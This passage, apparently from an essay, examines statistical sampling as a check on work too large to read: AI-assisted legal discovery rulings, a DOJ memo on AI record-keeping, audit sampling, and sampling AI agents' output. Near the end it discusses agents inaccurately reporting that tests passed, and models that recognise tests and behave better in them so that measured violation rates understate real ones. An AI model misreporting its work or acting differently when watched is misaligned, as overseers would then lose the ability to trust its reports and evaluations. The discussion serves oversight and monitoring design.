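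The law also forbids lawyers to delegate "the practice of law" to generative AI. Arnold & Porter reads this as letting AI assist with document review while the lawyer keeps the legal judgment. It is unclear how much legal judgment is involved in a review like LinkedIn's, where a language model made the final decisions. Under the reasoning in *Lola*, purely mechanical sorting would not count as practicing law, but California courts don't have to follow a ruling on North Carolina law. If "any citations" includes citations to evidence, a lawyer will also have to verify each email that a brief relies on, even if software chose it and nobody read most of the other emails.

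In November 2026, District Judge Vernon Oliver of Connecticut upheld an order that the Conservation Law Foundation disclose to Shell its expert's AI prompts. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the lawsuit alleges that a fuel terminal in New Haven was unprepared for severe weather and flooding. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) explains that the team of the expert, Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter the documents for her. She testified that she had used "AI as a sieve".

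The magistrate judge had held in May that the prompts were part of the expert's method. ACEDS, an association for discovery specialists, calls that ruling the first of its kind. Arnold & Porter (2026) contrast it with *Warner*, which concerned AI materials that a litigant without a lawyer had prepared for the case. Oliver also relied on Rule 26, which requires an expert's report to disclose the basis for her opinions. He held that the prompts were part of that basis because they determined which documents she reviewed.

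The foundation told Shell in August 2025 that it had not stored the experimental prompts. It later objected that the order would make it disclose material that does not exist, according to E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*. eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can't Delay* (2026) quotes Shell's answer that AI "is not entitled to any special, unwritten discovery rules." The foundation has until December 18 to comply.

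Shell will therefore receive more information about how an expert chose her documents than LinkedIn's opponents received about how the company chose the documents it produced. The difference makes sense up to a point, because an expert draws conclusions from the documents she reads, and one that her prompts left out might contradict her, whereas a party that hands over emails is not offering an opinion based on them. Peck had made a similar distinction in *Da Silva Moore*, when he refused to apply the rules on expert evidence to MSL's search.

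That line is harder to defend when a company argues that its own records contain no sign of wrongdoing. The company is then relying on what its search did not find, so its opponent has as good a reason to ask about the search as Shell had to ask about the prompts.

On December 3, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to examine whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed an AI system to do, what they decided and what the system did. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that reprices a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight with no employee involved.

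Under Blanche's memo, prosecutors should ask whether a company had good reason to choose zero data retention, an arrangement in which the AI provider does not store prompts and outputs. They should also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems. A company can't satisfy prosecutors merely by showing that it instructed the agent to "follow the law". The memo creates no new legal obligations and doesn't prescribe a way of keeping records.

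A prosecutor investigating the overnight order needs to know what happened with that supplier, and an estimate that 98% of the agent's orders were proper would not help. But the memo only requires the company to be able to find the right records later, not to have someone read every record as the agent creates it. Storing records costs far less than reading them. Parties in discovery already have to preserve the documents they reject, even if nobody reads them.

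These rules all concern a particular citation, opinion or transaction. In discovery, a judge more often has to decide whether a search found enough of the relevant documents, and a sample is good evidence of how much it found.

### The conditions that made sampling workable

Sampling suited discovery because the task had five convenient features:

1. A person can judge each item. A lawyer who knows the case can usually read an email and decide whether it is responsive.
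2. The population is fixed. The party has a list of its documents and can draw from all of it.
3. The sample is random. Neither the lawyers nor the software choose which documents to test.
4. A typical miss is tolerable. Most missed documents are minor or repeat what others contain.
5. Items do not change when someone examines them. An old email contains the same words whether or not a lawyer opens it.

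None of these conditions holds perfectly. Lawyers disagree about which documents are responsive, so the better protocols have one well-informed person code the sample blind. New documents arrive during a long case, and search terms can remove others before anyone draws the sample. The party that draws the sample usually has an interest in the result. A random sample will also almost never find a single missing document, even when that document would have decided the case.

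A larger sample doesn't help if the reader can't recognize a responsive email or the party drew the sample from the wrong set. Reading ten times as many documents only makes a wrong estimate more precise. Most arguments about sampling in *Da Silva Moore* and later cases were about sample sizes, such as 2,399 documents, but the reader's judgment and the source of the sample deserve at least as much attention.

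### Sampling in financial audits

Auditors relied on samples long before lawyers did. A large company records too many transactions for auditors to check them all, so they aim for "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it is big enough to affect investors' decisions.

Suppose customers owe a company $50 million on thousands of invoices, and the auditors can tolerate an overstatement of up to $1 million. One common method samples dollars instead of invoices, so larger invoices are more likely to be in the sample. By the rule of three, the auditors need to sample about 3 × 50, or 150, dollars. They number the dollars from one to 50 million, start at a random point and take every 333,333rd one. Any invoice of at least $333,333 is certain to be in the sample, while a $5,000 invoice has a 1.5% chance. If all the sampled invoices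 are correct, the auditors can be about 95% confident that the total overstatement is below $1 million.

Auditors can use dollar amounts to give larger items a better chance of being sampled. They can then make large misses unlikely and accept small ones, which meets the fourth condition much better than a random sample of email does. Lawyers can't weight a sample of email by importance because nobody knows how much an email matters until someone reads it.

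Auditors who sample dollars can't find an invoice that the company left out of its books, because it has no recorded dollars to sample. Similarly, an email that the search terms removed can't turn up in a sample of what remains. Auditors therefore also start from other records. They might check that each shipment in a set of shipping documents led to an invoice.

In 1938, managers at the drug company McKesson & Robbins were found to have invented about $19 million of inventory and customer debts, roughly a fifth of the company's reported assets. The auditors had checked the paperwork, but the managers had forged it to be consistent, so checking a larger sample would not have helped. American accountants soon made it standard practice to watch companies count their inventory and to ask customers directly what they owed.

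Testing an email is easier than auditing in one respect, because a reviewer has to decide only what the email is about, not whether it is true. But auditors are better placed to test. Although the company pays them, they must be independent of it and can ask for any record they need, while in discovery the responding party usually tests its own work.

### AI output too large to read

Organizations face a similar problem when their AI agents write more code, reports and messages than staff can read. Random sampling is an obvious tool, but AI output often meets the five conditions less well than old email or invoices do.

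Some output is hard to judge even for an expert who reads all of it. A lawyer can classify most emails in a minute or two, but a programmer may need hours to see that a change in one part of a program opens a security hole in another. Agents' reports about their own work raise the same difficulty as the McKesson papers. If an agent reports that it ran every test and all passed, a person can't confirm this by sampling such reports. They would have to check the test records or run the tests again.

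The population also keeps changing. A company may switch to a new model, rewrite its instructions or give an agent a new task the day after someone draws the sample. The result then describes only the earlier work. Somebody also has to keep the output, or there is nothing to sample. The records that Blanche wants prosecutors to ask about are therefore useful for routine checks as well as investigations.

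One mistake by an agent can do far more harm than a typical missed email. Suppose agents make 5,000 changes to a company's software each week, and one of them exposes customers' passwords. People who read 250 changes at random have a 95% chance of missing it. Agents can also act before anyone checks their work. A sample of last night's orders may reveal a wrong price only after the supplier has received the order.

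The fifth condition poses the most distinctive difficulty because a model, unlike an email, may suspect that it is being tested. Researchers have seen models voice this suspicion during safety tests, though this does not show that the suspicion changes their behavior. But if a model can tell tests from real work and behaves better in tests, the results will be misleading.

Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 90% of tests. Testers would see violations in only 0.5% of tests. Running 10,000 tests would measure that figure precisely, but it would still be a tenth of the real rate.

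Checking real work after the model has finished it avoids much of this problem. If people choose completed tasks at random, the model can't adjust its work on the ones they will read, and its saved output is as fixed as an old email. Reviewers still have to recognize violations, and for serious actions a check afterward may come too late. An organization can require a person's approval before an agent sends money, deletes data or changes a security setting, since these actions are usually few enough to check individually.

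Sampling is still a sensible choice for much routine output. Suppose a company's AI writes 200,000 replies to customers in a month, mostly about deliveries and returns. Staff can check each reply against the customer's order, the set of replies is complete, and most mistakes cost little to fix. Reading every reply at two minutes each would take about 6,700 hours, while reading a random sample of 600 would take 20. If six of those are wrong, the estimated error rate is 1%, with a 95% range of about 0.4% to 2.2%, which is precise enough to decide whether the system needs work. The company could then review every large refund separately, as auditors do with the largest invoices.
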